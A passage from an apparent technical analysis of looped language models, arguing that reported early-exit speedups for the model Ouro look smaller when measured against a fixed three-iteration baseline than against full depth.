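Another part of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Popescu and colleagues' speedups and those from continuous depth batching are relative to full depth. Running every token for three iterations would make Ouro about 1.33 times as fast in ordinary batches, without a halting head or special scheduler. Only the upper ends of the two reported ranges beat that; the lower ends are 1.24 and 1.32. The GSM8K comparison suggests that early exit also gives better answers than a fixed depth equal to its average. But these fixed depths come from cutting short a model trained for four iterations, and none of these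 studies trained a model of Ouro's size for fewer.
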